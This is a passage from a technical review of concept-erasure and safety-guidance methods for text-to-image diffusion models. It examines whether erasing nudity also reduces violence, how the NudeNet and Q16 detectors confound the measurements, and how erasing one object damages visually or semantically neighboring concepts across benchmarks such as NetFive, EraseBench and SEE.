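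Steering and training can interfere with each other. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports tests of adding SLD to models already trained with DUO. For a model trained lightly against violence, SLD raised the rate of successful defense from 19% to 58%. It added only two points for a model whose training already gave 75%, and it lowered the rate from 61% to 56% for the most heavily trained model. One likely reason is that once training has weakened a concept, the text describing the harm no longer clearly pushes the image toward it. Li and colleagues' vectors may have lost some of their effect on ESD for the same reason.

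Directions in the original model are therefore a poor guide to the effects of training. Steering away from hate with SLD raised nudity in Xiang and colleagues' main test, but AlignGuard's hate adapter reduced harm on sexual prompts more than any other adapter did. SLD only pushes away from "hate", while AlignGuard's training also gave the model safe, often cheerful pictures to move toward.

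## Whether the detectors can tell less violence from less nudity

The claim that training against nudity also reduces violence rests on three premises:

1. I2P's "violence" prompts get their high scores from violent images, not nude ones.
2. When the detectors flag fewer of those images, the images contain less violence.
3. The fall comes from a link between nudity and violence inside the model, and not from the model drawing fewer people or worse pictures.

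Any of these could be false without changing a single published number.

### What a "violence" prompt asks for

Schramowski and colleagues labeled the prompts in I2P by keyword search, taking up to 250 results for each keyword from Lexica, a gallery that ranks images by their CLIP similarity to the search term. A prompt therefore has the label "violence" because one image made from it resembled a keyword, though another image from the same prompt might not.

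Some prompts have several labels, but the paper doesn't give the number that are both violent and sexual. Its 26 searches returned at most 6,500 results, and 4,703 prompts remained after deduplication, so there were at most 1,797 repeats. Some of these fell within a single category, since "violence" and "violence acts" were separate searches. The maximum of 1,797 limits the total overlap between categories but is little help in estimating the overlap between any particular pair. The public dataset lists every prompt's labels, so anyone can count the prompts that are both violent and sexual.

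Dropping the prompts with both labels would not be enough, because prompts without a sexual label can also produce nude images. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, ran NudeNet on images from all of I2P and from a subset of 931 prompts, the same number as in the sexual category. For unmodified Stable Diffusion, NudeNet found nudity in 17.8% of the full set (about 837 images) and 24.8% of the subset (about 231). The subset's count used a longer list of body parts, so if the other settings were the same, at least 606 of the 837 nude images came from prompts outside the subset.

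The 837 may be too high, since other researchers found far less nudity with the same prompts. But the results for Diff-QuickFix, which edits the text encoder to remove nudity, support the same conclusion. It produced 95 nude images on the full set and 66 on the subset, so at least 29 came from prompts outside the subset.

The data in I2P could partly solve this problem. For every prompt, the dataset lists how many of ten test images NudeNet flagged and how many Q16 flagged. A researcher could repeat the ESD comparison using only prompts whose sole label is "violence" and for which NudeNet flagged none of the ten images.

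### What the detectors react to

Q16 assigns the same label to a stabbing, a swastika and a drug deal, and it also flags many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimated its false-positive rate as roughly the share of images still flagged under their strongest steering, which was 14% for violence prompts and 6% for sexual prompts. This estimate rests on their assumption that most of those remaining flags were errors.

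If the supposed errors are real, they distort the transfer ratio. For ESD at η = 1, subtracting them from the rates before and after erasure changes the relative fall from 14% to 21% for violence and from 54% to 66% for sexual content, which raises the ratio from 0.26 to 0.32.

Q16 can also miss real transfer because, according to Schramowski and colleagues, it still flags some images after their harmful content has been considerably reduced. Weak steering usually removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. Q16 may therefore still flag an image of a wounded man with less blood on him, even though the model now produces less gore.

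NudeNet also makes errors. It still reported some male genitals after erasure with ESD, but Gandikota and colleagues checked these detections by hand and found that ESD had removed male genitals completely. Such false positives probably also explain an odd result for the erasure method Receler (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), where NudeNet reported seven male genitals before nudity erasure and nine after it.

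NudeNet's settings can matter even more, because they also affect the combined rates. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues measured a rate of 35% on sexual prompts, while Huang and colleagues measured 60.2%. Their rates on violence prompts were close, at 43% and 46.3%. This pattern would appear if Huang and colleagues counted more body parts as nudity, which would also change the divisor of every transfer ratio.

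### A fall of a fifth with the same violence

Suppose a model makes 100 images from violence prompts, and a detector flags any image that contains violence, nudity or both. A developer then erases nudity perfectly and changes nothing else.

| Images out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, everyone clothed | 28 | 32 |
| Violent and nude | 4 | 0 |
| Nude but not violent | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 68 |
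| **Flagged by the detector** | **40** | **32** |
| **Actually violent** | **32** | **32** |

The "violence" score falls by 20%, but the same number of images show violence as before. The entire fall comes from eight nude images that were never violent.

Even fewer nude images would explain ESD's result at η = 1. By NudeNet's count, ESD removed 83% of nudity. If about seven of every 100 images from violence prompts had been nude and otherwise harmless, removing 83% of them would account for the entire fall from 0.43 to 0.37.

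Whether seven in 100 is realistic depends on which NudeNet detections counted as inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals, and Huang and colleagues' table lists just 25 detections of exposed genitals in the original model's 4,703 images. If Gandikota and colleagues followed the same rule, NudeNet could have had little effect on the violence score, and Q16 must have flagged nearly all the nude images that disappeared. That is possible, but Q16 is weak at recognizing nudity. If they also counted exposed breasts, seven in 100 is much more plausible. Separate NudeNet and Q16 rates for the violence prompts would largely answer the question.

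### Two detectors, two sensitivities

In the steering tests, Xiang and colleagues used Q16 for violent prompts and NudeNet for sexual prompts. Using different detectors could by itself make violence look easier to suppress accidentally.

Each prompt set had three mismatched steering directions, such as hate or illegal activity. On violent prompts, all three lowered the Q16 rate, from 52.8% to an average of 26.5%. On sexual prompts, the three mismatched directions barely changed the NudeNet rate, which went from 67.2% to an average of 65.5%.

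If steering removed every weapon from both sets of images and changed nothing else, Q16 would flag fewer of the violent images, but NudeNet would find as much bare skin as before. The results would then suggest one-way transfer, even though steering had done the same thing to both sets.

The detectors can't account for the whole asymmetry, because it reversed with the shortest word list and nearly vanished on Stable Diffusion 3. A simple way to check how much they contribute would be to run both detectors on both sets and publish all four rates. If steering away from violence also lowered Q16's rate on sexual prompts by about half, most of the asymmetry would come from the detectors.

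### Fewer people and different pictures

Most violence in pictures happens to people. Leaving aside violence without people in it, we can write

violent images = images with people × share of those that are violent

Suppose 80% of images from violence prompts show people, and half of those are violent, so the violence rate is 40%. If erasing nudity reduces the share with people to 64%, and half of those are still violent, the violence rate falls to 32%. This is again a fall of a fifth, but this time fewer images really are violent. However, an image that shows people is just as likely to be violent as before.

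Erasing a concept can unintentionally remove people from images. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Score Forgetting Distillation*, compared methods for erasing celebrities. Using ESD-x to erase Brad Pitt raised the share of images without a detectable face from 10.4% to 34.7%. By the usual measure ESD-x had succeeded, since a celebrity detector's score for Pitt fell from 60.6% to 2.0%. Nudity erasure acts on the human body, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

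Damaged pictures cause a related problem, because NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe. Well-made pictures that ignore the prompt can also make the scores misleading. In Schramowski and colleagues' user study on ordinary prompts, people increasingly preferred the steered pictures as the steering got stronger. The researchers suspected that these pictures showed more positive content, "for instance happy pets". If a prompt for a massacre produced a happy pet, the violence score would improve, but the cause might be a general pull toward pleasant pictures, like the one AlignGuard's adapters seem to have learned, rather than a link between violence and nudity.

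### Old baselines with a different target

Published comparisons can also mislead if they omit the concept each model targets. *SafeDiffusion-R1* compares its models, trained on nudity prompts, with older erasure methods on all seven I2P categories. The rates for the original model and five of the methods exactly match those in Huang and colleagues' 2023 table. The five include ESD, Receler and UCE, which edits the cross-attention matrices in a single calculation.

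Huang and colleagues used each method to train two models, one targeting "nudity" and the other targeting a list of harms that included hate, harassment and violence. They measured nudity with NudeNet, and the wider set of harms with NudeNet and Q16 together. They don't specify in the caption of their seven-category table which models it covers, but given this setup, the models are almost certainly the ones targeting the list.

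| Model in the *SafeDiffusion-R1* table | Violence prompts | Sexual prompts | Apparent transfer ratio | Was violence a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 60.2% | – | – |
| ESD | 35.1% | 35.0% | 0.58 | Almost certainly |
| UCE | 34.1% | 25.5% | 0.46 | Almost certainly |
| Receler | 27.1% | 29.4% | 0.81 | Almost certainly |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1*, no safe phrases | 32.0% | 27.2% | 0.56 | No |
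| *SafeDiffusion-R1*, main model | 17.3% | 11.6% | 0.78 | Yes, in the reward phrases |

The three older models provide no evidence of transfer because they are not nudity-only models. If they were mistaken for nudity-only models, all three would appear to show strong transfer. For ESD trained only on "nudity", the better figures are the 0.26 from Gandikota and colleagues and the 0.13 from the later test of the same weights.

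The correction helps *SafeDiffusion-R1*. Its variant without safe phrases scored slightly lower on violence prompts than ESD and UCE, even though they targeted violence and it did not. But the scoring may differ, because Huang and colleagues used both detectors, while *SafeDiffusion-R1* names only Q16. If an image counted when either detector flagged it, as in Schramowski and colleagues' metric, switching to Q16 alone could lower the score for the same images but never raise it. The falls in violence of 63% for the main model and 31% for the variant may therefore both be too large, though the gap between the two models is unaffected.

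*SafeDiffusion-R1* also has a separate table of exposed body parts, where the Receler row matches the results of Huang and colleagues' nudity-only model. The paper therefore uses the name "Receler" for two different models.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would start with prompts that each contain only one kind of harm. The violence prompts could include "two fully dressed men fighting outside a bar" and some without people, such as "a bloodstained axe on a table". The sexual prompts would contain no weapons, injuries or threats.

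The researchers would then train copies of the same model with the same method, one to suppress nudity, one to suppress violence, and one to suppress a harmless object. The harmless-object copy is the control for general damage, so its training should be strong enough to degrade ordinary pictures as much as the nudity training does. Gandikota and colleagues have already trained ten ESD-u models that each erase one object, such as a French horn or a parachute. Running these on violence prompts would be an easy first step.

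For each image, a judge would answer separate questions about whether it shows violence, how severe the violence is, whether it shows nudity, and whether the rest of the scene matches the prompt. The judge could be a vision-language model, provided that people check a sample of its answers. A separate detector would count people. The explanations predict different results for the nudity-trained copy and the control:

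| Explanation | Violence found by the judge | Violence among images with people | Violence after erasing a harmless object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nude images disappeared | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The model draws fewer people | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless people disappear there too |
| The pictures got worse | Falls | Falls | Falls by a similar amount |
| Suppression really transfers | Falls | Falls | Falls little or not at all |

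The bloodstained axe gives a further check. If people are disappearing, the fights should become rarer but the axe should keep its blood.

Preference training and reward training need another control, because they may pull a model toward cheerful pictures in a way that erasing a French horn doesn't. Researchers could train an extra adapter on pairs of gloomy and cheerful images with no harmful content. If it reduced violence as much as the nudity adapter did, there would be no reason to attribute the nudity adapter's effect on violence to its training on nudity.

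The test would need about 5,000 images per model, or ten for each of 500 prompts, to detect a fall in violence as small as the 0.03 found in the repeat measurement of ESD. This assumes independent images, rates near 0.4, and a threshold of three standard errors.

Researchers have already used several parts of this design. Chen and colleagues counted missing faces, and Lei and colleagues used a judge to assess banned and allowed content. Huang and colleagues used separate adversarial prompts for violence and nudity, and Receler failed on 59.2% of the violence prompts and 1.1% of the nudity prompts. A failure meant that the model produced a concept it had been trained to erase, so these figures don't measure transfer.

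Lee and colleagues asked a vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B, to check each image for nudity, child exploitation, gore, hate and illegal activity in turn, then give a single safety score from 1 to 5. RECE, an existing erasure method, did about as well as their own method by NudeNet's count but worse by the model's score. The averaged score doesn't show which harm caused the difference, because explicit nudity and graphic violence both earn a 1. But the model's written answers do contain a separate verdict for each category. In a published example, it gave a nude statue a 1 for nudity and found no violation in the other four categories. Saving those five verdicts for each image would make it possible to measure transfer with the same model.

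## Erasing one object and measuring its neighbors

Objects make clearer test cases than harmful content. A picture of a French horn has one correct label, and ordinary image classifiers are good at identifying it. Researchers can therefore erase one object from a model, prompt it for many others, and count how many of those a classifier still recognizes.

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten easily recognized classes in 2023, using a separate ESD-u model for each. The classes came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each model generated 500 images of each of the ten classes, and a classifier called ResNet-50 labeled each image with its most likely class. The table shows six of the erasures and the average of all ten.

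| Erased object | Erased object still recognized | Other nine, before | Other nine, after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% | 26.4 |
| Garbage truck | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% | 25.9 |
| Cassette player | 0.6% | 85.1% | 64.5% | 20.6 |
| English springer | 6.2% | 76.6% | 62.6% | 14.0 |
| Golf ball | 5.8% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 10.5 |
| Church | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% | 7.1 |
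| Average of all ten | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% | 15.0 |

The other objects lost an average of 15 points, about twice what they lost when the researchers erased nudity at the same strength. The church model did the least damage, but it had mostly learned to leave out crosses, and more than half of its churches were still recognizable. But thorough erasure didn't always do more damage. Golf balls nearly vanished, yet the other objects lost only 10.5 points.

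This table measures damage to unrelated objects, such as a fish, a chain saw and a parachute, so it can't show whether erasing the French horn harms images of a similar object, such as a trombone, more than images of a gas pump.

### Mapping the damage

To test how erasing one object affects its neighbors, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used NetFive, a set of 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main object and four relatives, chosen for their visual similarity to the main object, as measured by which classes a classifier confused it with. For example, when Stable Diffusion generated 500 images of English springers, a breed of spaniel, the classifier's top ten guesses included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 images and "Border collie" for 39.

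The researchers define a model's generation capability for an object, G, using 500 images made from the object's name. G is the share of those images for which the name is among the classifier's five best guesses. The damage that erasing object a does to object b is then

Δ(a, b) = G(b) in the original model − G(b) after erasing a

Suppose the original model draws a recognizable trombone 98% of the time, and the model with French horns erased does so 60% of the time. The damage is 38 percentage points. Repeating this for every pair of objects gives a concept graph, in which each object is a point and the arrow from a to b is labeled with the damage to b from erasing a. The arrows need a direction because erasing a can hurt b more than erasing b hurts a.

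When Bui and colleagues erased "English springer" by mapping it to an empty prompt, its G fell to 0. G also dropped considerably for related breeds but stayed the same for almost everything else. The other erasures followed this pattern, so the graph is sparse, with large damage mainly between closely related concepts. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity" also had little effect on most of the 25 objects.

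The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small housing for church bells. Both got worse whatever the researchers erased, including dogs and Taylor Swift. The original model was already bad at drawing them, with a G of around 60%, compared with nearly 100% for most other objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same overall pattern, but its exceptions were the bell cote and the projector.

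One explanation is that erasure slightly degrades images of every object, but the classifier fails only on objects it could already barely recognize. Suppose each image has a clarity score and the classifier needs at least 50 to recognize the object. If an erasure lowers every score by 10 points, a school bus at 90 is still recognized but an oboe at 55 is not. The failures on fragile objects would then be evidence of widespread damage that is too small to change the results for other objects.

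Stricter measures support this. When Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's best guess, or used its confidence, they found weak effects on unrelated objects as well. By the best-guess measure, every erasure lowered the oboe's score by more than 30 points. This helps explain how the graph can be sparse when the ESD table, which also counted only best guesses, shows an average loss of 15 points.

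ESD also changes the model more than mapping an object to an empty prompt does. That mapping only removes the difference that the object's name makes to the noise prediction, while ESD at η = 1 reverses the difference, which is twice as large a change. The damage may be greatest among neighbors but still affect other concepts.

### What the model draws instead

An erased model still has to draw something when a prompt names the erased object. Bui and colleagues tested seven replacements for the same object in each group and found that the choice strongly affected the neighbors:

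- A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the object.
- A close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved the other objects best while still erasing the target.
- A broader category, such as "dog", still harmed related breeds and erased the target less completely.
- Unrelated objects and the empty prompt did about as much damage as each other, and more than a close relative.

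Replacing the erased object with a close relative probably affects its neighbors less because it requires a smaller change to the model. Suppose the noise prediction at one point is 0.30 for "English springer", 0.27 for "Clumber spaniel" and 0.10 for "golf ball". Training has to move the springer's prediction by 0.03 to match the spaniel's, or by 0.20 to match the golf ball's. If a setter's text vector receives 80% of the springer's change, the setter's prediction moves by 0.024 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

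*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this with ten targets, including a corgi, a knife and the Eiffel Tower. It erased each one with SPEED, a method that edits the weights by direct calculation, and varied only the replacement. The table gives the relative fall in how strongly the model's images matched each object's name. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the neighbors' fall by the target's.

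| Type of replacement | Example for "corgi" | Fall in target | Damage to neighbors | Damage to random concepts | Neighbor damage per unit of erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | Welsh corgi | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| Look-alike | Shiba inu | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| General word or empty prompt | dog | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| Sibling | poodle | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.15 |
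| Unrelated object | banana | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.18 |

The drops look small, probably because the score is a CLIP similarity, which stays well above zero even for a picture of the wrong object. In a separate test, the CLIP score for "cat" fell by only 24% when the share of recognizable cats went from 100% to zero, so a 25% drop may be close to full erasure.

Erasure damaged neighboring concepts six to ten times as much as random ones, whichever replacement was used. This is good evidence for locality, and it comes from a different erasure method and a different measure.

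Replacing the target with an unrelated object did twice as much damage to its neighbors as replacing it with a sibling, but it also erased the target more strongly. Per unit of erasure, using a sibling reduced the damage by only about 18%.

### Searching for the best replacement

Choosing a replacement by hand is impractical for a long list of targets, so Bui and colleagues automated the search. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure or AGE, uses one loss for both the model and the replacement:

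loss = ‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(replacement)‖² + λ × ‖ε_new(replacement) − ε_old(replacement)‖²

Here ε_old and ε_new are the noise predictions of the original and edited models, and λ is set to 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so that it treats the target like the replacement and still draws the replacement as before. The search adjusts the replacement to increase the loss. It avoids synonyms, because their predictions are too close to the target's, and favors concepts that the edit is currently damaging, which are probably neighbors if damage is local. The second half of the loss then protects whatever concept the search finds.

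The procedure has five steps:

1. For each target, take the 100 concepts from a word list whose text vectors are closest to the target's, and give them equal weights.
2. Pick a target and mix its candidates' text vectors according to their weights, sharpened so that a few candidates dominate.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to raise the loss.
4. Use the new mixture as the replacement, and adjust the model slightly to lower the loss.
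5. Save the weights for that target and return to step 2, for 1,000 training steps in total.

The word list has a large effect. When ChatGPT supplied 100 things resembling each target, the search for "church" selected candidates such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". With these lists, the erased objects remained among the classifier's top five guesses in 58% of images, compared with 6.5% when the list was ImageNet's class names.

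When the researchers erased five of the ten ImageNet classes at once, AGE preserved the other five very well. By the five-guess measure, the original model's images of those other five were recognizable 97.6% of the time. This fell to 95.6% with AGE, 79.9% with the best earlier method and 56.1% with ESD. AGE also erased the five target classes slightly more thoroughly than ESD did. Its advantage in preserving the other classes was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 83.4% of images were recognizable with AGE and 75.5% with ESD.

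In a harder test, Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive objects together, then checked 25 similar concepts, such as a guitar and a tractor, and 50 unrelated ones. The averages for the two sets are calculated here from the published groups.

| Model | Erased objects still recognized | Similar concepts recognized | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
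| ESD | 21.7% | 61.2% | 77.5% |
| AGE, ImageNet names | 34.4% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| AGE, hand-picked words | 31.4% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| AGE, common English words | 19.8% | 65.6% | 78.1% |

ESD lowered scores by 36 points for the similar concepts and 19 points for the unrelated ones. With this many erasures, being unrelated to the erased concepts no longer gave much protection.

Two versions of AGE preserved far more than ESD but left about a third of the erased objects recognizable. The version that used common English words erased slightly more than ESD, but preserved similar concepts only four points better and unrelated ones less than one point better. Most of AGE's advantage in this test therefore came from erasing less. With five classes, however, AGE erased at least as thoroughly as ESD and did much less damage, so erasing less doesn't explain its success there.

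### Protecting the neighbors

SELECT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses a replacement and a list of neighbors to protect before erasure begins. A language model proposes siblings of the target, which belong to the same category but cannot be the same thing. SELECT then drops candidates that strongly suggest the target's usual associations, such as "red" and "wound" for blood. It ranks the rest by how natural a prompt sounds when they replace the target.

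The best candidate becomes the replacement, and the erasure method receives the next few as concepts to leave unchanged. For "corgi", the replacement was "dachshund" and the protected neighbors were the poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug.

Zhang and colleagues tested SELECT with SPEED on nine targets. With SELECT, CLIP recognized neighbors in 92.5% of images, compared with 91.4% when the replacement was an empty prompt and 91.6% when it was a general word, a gain of only about one point. SELECT mainly improved erasure, with CLIP still recognizing the target in only 0.5% of images, compared with 45.9% for the empty prompt and 35.6% for the general word.

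The cat is the clearest example. With an empty prompt as the replacement, 85% of the "erased" cats were still recognizable, so the neighbors unsurprisingly survived. With SELECT, no cats were recognizable, yet neighbor accuracy was 99.6%, close to the original model's 99.8%. SELECT did less well on the pig, where neighbor accuracy was two percentage points lower than with the empty prompt.

These results show that thorough erasure can leave some neighbors intact, but the neighbors were fairly easy cases. The protected list for "cat" contained a raccoon, a lion, a tiger, a bear and a wolf, which are much easier to tell from a cat than a Clumber spaniel is from a springer. If the tested neighbors were also the protected ones, the results are little evidence about relatives left off the list.

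Objects can also be neighbors because they have similar shapes or because people hold them in similar ways. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with guns and cameras. Some erasure methods train on reference images as well as words, which can remove the target more completely but may also suppress anything with a similar shape. The paper's method, TICoE, is meant to describe the target more precisely.

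GPT-5 writes many descriptions of the target, and each training step uses a random weighted average of their text vectors. Stable Diffusion also generates 200 images of the target, and a small network trained alongside the model combines their features at three scales to capture both fine detail and overall shape. The loss is essentially the same as ESD's. It includes no list of neighbors and no reward for preserving them, so any protection for them has to come from the more precise description of the target.

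The table shows how often CLIP recognized objects that look like the target or appear in similar settings. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that uses both words and images.

| Method | Camera, gun erased | Phone, gun erased | Umbrella, gun erased | Goldfish, tench erased | Whale, tench erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| ESD | 68.3% | 79.6% | 92.6% | 75.9% | 75.6% |
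| UCE | 87.3% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 59.6% | 75.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 53.1% | 55.6% | 48.2% | 60.0% |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

Camera accuracy was 24 points higher with TICoE than with ESD, and 52 points higher than with Co-Erasing. TICoE also erased guns more thoroughly. Optimized adversarial prompts recovered a gun 2% of the time, compared with 20% for ESD and 10% for Co-Erasing. A method can therefore erase an object almost completely while leaving its look-alikes nearly intact.

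The result is sensitive to the settings, however. Using 100 reference images instead of 200 lowered the preservation score from 92.1% to 74.6%, and changing the weight given to image features lowered it to as little as 71.4%. The researchers seem to have chosen their settings using the same kind of test, which may make the method look better than it is. The percentages also suggest that the test used only about 50 to 65 pictures per object, so small differences mean little.

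In a further comparison, every method used the same GPT-5 descriptions. UCE then erased guns more reliably, but its preservation score, apparently again measured on cameras, fell from 87.3% to 39.7%. Evidently, a broader description of the target can make spillover much worse unless the erasure method also becomes more selective.

Closely related breeds and flowers are a harder test. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) used 94 dog breeds and 34 kinds of flower. Its method, NLCE, needs no training and finds ten neighbors for each target among Wikipedia titles, using text similarity, popularity and visual similarity. The neighbor lists are imperfect. The list for the alpine sea holly includes honeysuckle, but also a Portuguese ship (Flor de la Mar) and a high point in Kansas (Mount Sunflower).

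NLCE then edits the cross-attention matrices so that a vector x becomes

x′ = x − β × T(x) + γ × N(T(x))

T(x) is the part of x along the target's directions, and N keeps the part of its input along the neighbors' directions. The edit removes what a concept shares with the target, then puts back the part also shared with the neighbors.

Consider a two-dimensional example with β = γ = 1, where the target is (1, 0) and a neighbor is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the target's direction alone would change the neighbor to (0, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. The removed part is (0.8, 0), which N maps to (0.51, 0.38). Adding this back gives (0.51, 0.98), which has a similarity of 0.90. The target itself becomes (0.64, 0.48), a weaker version of the neighbor, so the neighbor also serves as the replacement.

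During generation, NLCE also looks for places in the picture that still respond to the target and sets the network's features there to zero.

Shi and colleagues erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time, and after each erasure tested all the other flowers or breeds. The table averages the results of the four erasures. GLoCE is an earlier method that tries to change only the part of the picture containing the target.

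| Method | Target still recognized | Other breeds or flowers recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| ESD-u | 15% | 55% |
| UCE | 9% | 56% |
| ESD-x | 12% | 62% |
| RECE | 0% | 67% |
| SLD | 6% | 69% |
| GLoCE | 59% | 76% |
| NLCE | 7% | 80% |

NLCE preserved 25 more points of accuracy on neighboring classes than ESD-u, and 13 more than RECE, which erased every target completely. But erasing a single breed or flower still reduced accuracy on the others by a fifth. Erasure may not have caused all of that loss. The researchers tested only classes that the original model drew reliably, using 25 pictures of each. If they chose the classes based on those same pictures, generating new ones could lower the score even with nothing erased.

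After erasing ten breeds at once, NLCE kept 92% of the accuracy on the remaining breeds, more than after erasing just one. ESD-u kept 27%. When ten flowers were erased, the figures were 92% and 29%. NLCE did better with ten targets because it stores a separate edit for each one and applies it only when the prompt names that target or something very close to it, so most prompts for other breeds run on an almost unmodified model.

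The switch left about a quarter of the erased breeds and flowers recognizable. It avoids spillover without separating the concepts inside the model, so it works only if the program can detect from the prompt that the target is likely to appear. That is easy for "bluetick", one of the erased dog breeds, but nudity often appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it.

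## Erased parents, surviving children and damaged siblings

In a family tree of concepts, "animal" is the parent of "dog", "beagle" is a child and "wolf" is a sibling. Erasing "dog" should also erase "beagle" but leave "wolf" unchanged. Bui and colleagues' concept graph mostly shows what happens to siblings. In 2025, two research teams also tested children, and found that erasure often leaves them intact and often damages siblings.

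### Four kinds of neighbor

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *EraseBench*, assembled a benchmark of more than 100 concepts and 1,000 prompts. A language model proposed neighbors for each target, and the researchers removed any that image models struggled to draw. The main concepts fall into four groups:

- Ten animals, each with synonyms or subtypes that should disappear and look-alikes that should stay. For "cat", the first list includes "kitten" and "British shorthair", and the second includes "tiger" and "panther".
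- Fifteen artists, each with two others who painted in a similar style, such as Camille Pissarro for Claude Monet.
- Narrow concepts such as "goldfish", tested with others from the same category, such as "guppy".
- Pairs that people often mention together, such as "lock" and "key" or "sun" and "moon".

The benchmark's third group is called "subset-superset", and the paper illustrates it with black cats and cats in general. But most of the published examples are siblings, such as lattes and espressos or lemons and limes, so the group provides little evidence about whether erasing a child concept harms its parent.

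Amara and colleagues erased one target at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD, UCE and Receler, they tested MACE, which trains a small adapter for each target, and AdvUnlearn, which resembles ESD but also trains the model to resist adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP still recognized the neighbors meant to survive.

| Method | Look-alike animals | Similar artists | Same category | Pairs |
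|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 36.7% | 57.5% |
| Average relative fall | 19% | 42% | 31% | 21% |

Artists had the largest relative loss of the four groups under every method, averaging 42%. Painters from the same movement share brushwork and colors that fill the whole picture, so an edit has little to separate them by. However, CLIP recognized only 69% of the artists' styles before any erasure. As with the oboe in Bui and colleagues' tests, a little damage may be enough to make a barely recognizable concept fail.

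The same thing happened within the goldfish's category. CLIP recognized guppies 65% of the time at first, but that rate fell to 39% or less under every method. Clownfish started at 100% and stayed at 95% or more, except under Receler, which cut the rate to 19%.

Pairs such as lock and key are relevant to nudity and violence, which may be linked mainly by appearing together. A key looks little like a lock, but erasing "lock" with ESD lowered the rate of recognizable keys from 98% to 59%, and Receler lowered it to 30%. Suppression can apparently spread between things that only go together, but it doesn't always spread far. Saucers usually sit under cups, yet erasing "cup" lowered the rate of recognizable saucers by only 7 to 19 percentage points.

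UCE did by far the least damage, partly because it erased the least. CLIP still recognized 42% of the erased animals after UCE, compared with 8% after Receler. Recognition rates also understate UCE's damage, because a tiger with a misplaced leg can still be recognizable. Amara and colleagues scored pictures with a model trained on people's ratings of visible distortions, with higher scores meaning fewer distortions. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, about as far as it fell with MACE or AdvUnlearn. Eleven volunteers who compared pictures of neighbors from the original model and from UCE preferred the original's for overall quality and for having fewer distortions.

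### British shorthairs and panthers

The results for individual animals show children and siblings side by side. This table picks out one of each for "cat" and for "goat".

| Method | British shorthair (should go) | Panther (should stay) | Boer goat (should go) | Sheep (should stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| ESD | 47% | 42% | 27% | 69% |
| UCE | 64% | 68% | 71% | 37% |
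| MACE | 45% | 45% | 47% | 74% |
| AdvUnlearn | 37% | 77% | 6% | 95% |
| Receler | 14% | 15% | 0% | 28% |

After ESD erased "cat", the model still produced British shorthairs slightly more often than panthers. UCE did worse with "goat", leaving 71% of Boer goats but only 37% of sheep. Receler removed almost all the child concepts, but also most of the sibling concepts.

AdvUnlearn separated the two groups well in these four columns, so the failure isn't inevitable. But it still generated recognizable kittens 87% of the time, and across all ten animals it left 39% of the synonyms and subtypes intact.

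With all five methods, CLIP still recognized every picture of a house or hot air balloon. This fits the earlier finding that damage is mostly local, but these subjects are so easy to recognize that the test could miss a moderate loss of quality.

### "Car", "red car" and "red bus"

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark around the family tree itself. Called Side Effect Evaluation, or SEE, it has 79 everyday objects grouped under 11 general words, such as "vehicle", "animal" and "food". The researchers then added attributes to each object:

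- size: small, medium or large
- color: red, green or blue
- material: wooden, rubber or metallic

A prompt can also leave out any of these attributes, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". That makes 5,056 prompts in all. If the target is "car", all 64 car prompts should stop producing cars, and the other 4,992 prompts should work as before.

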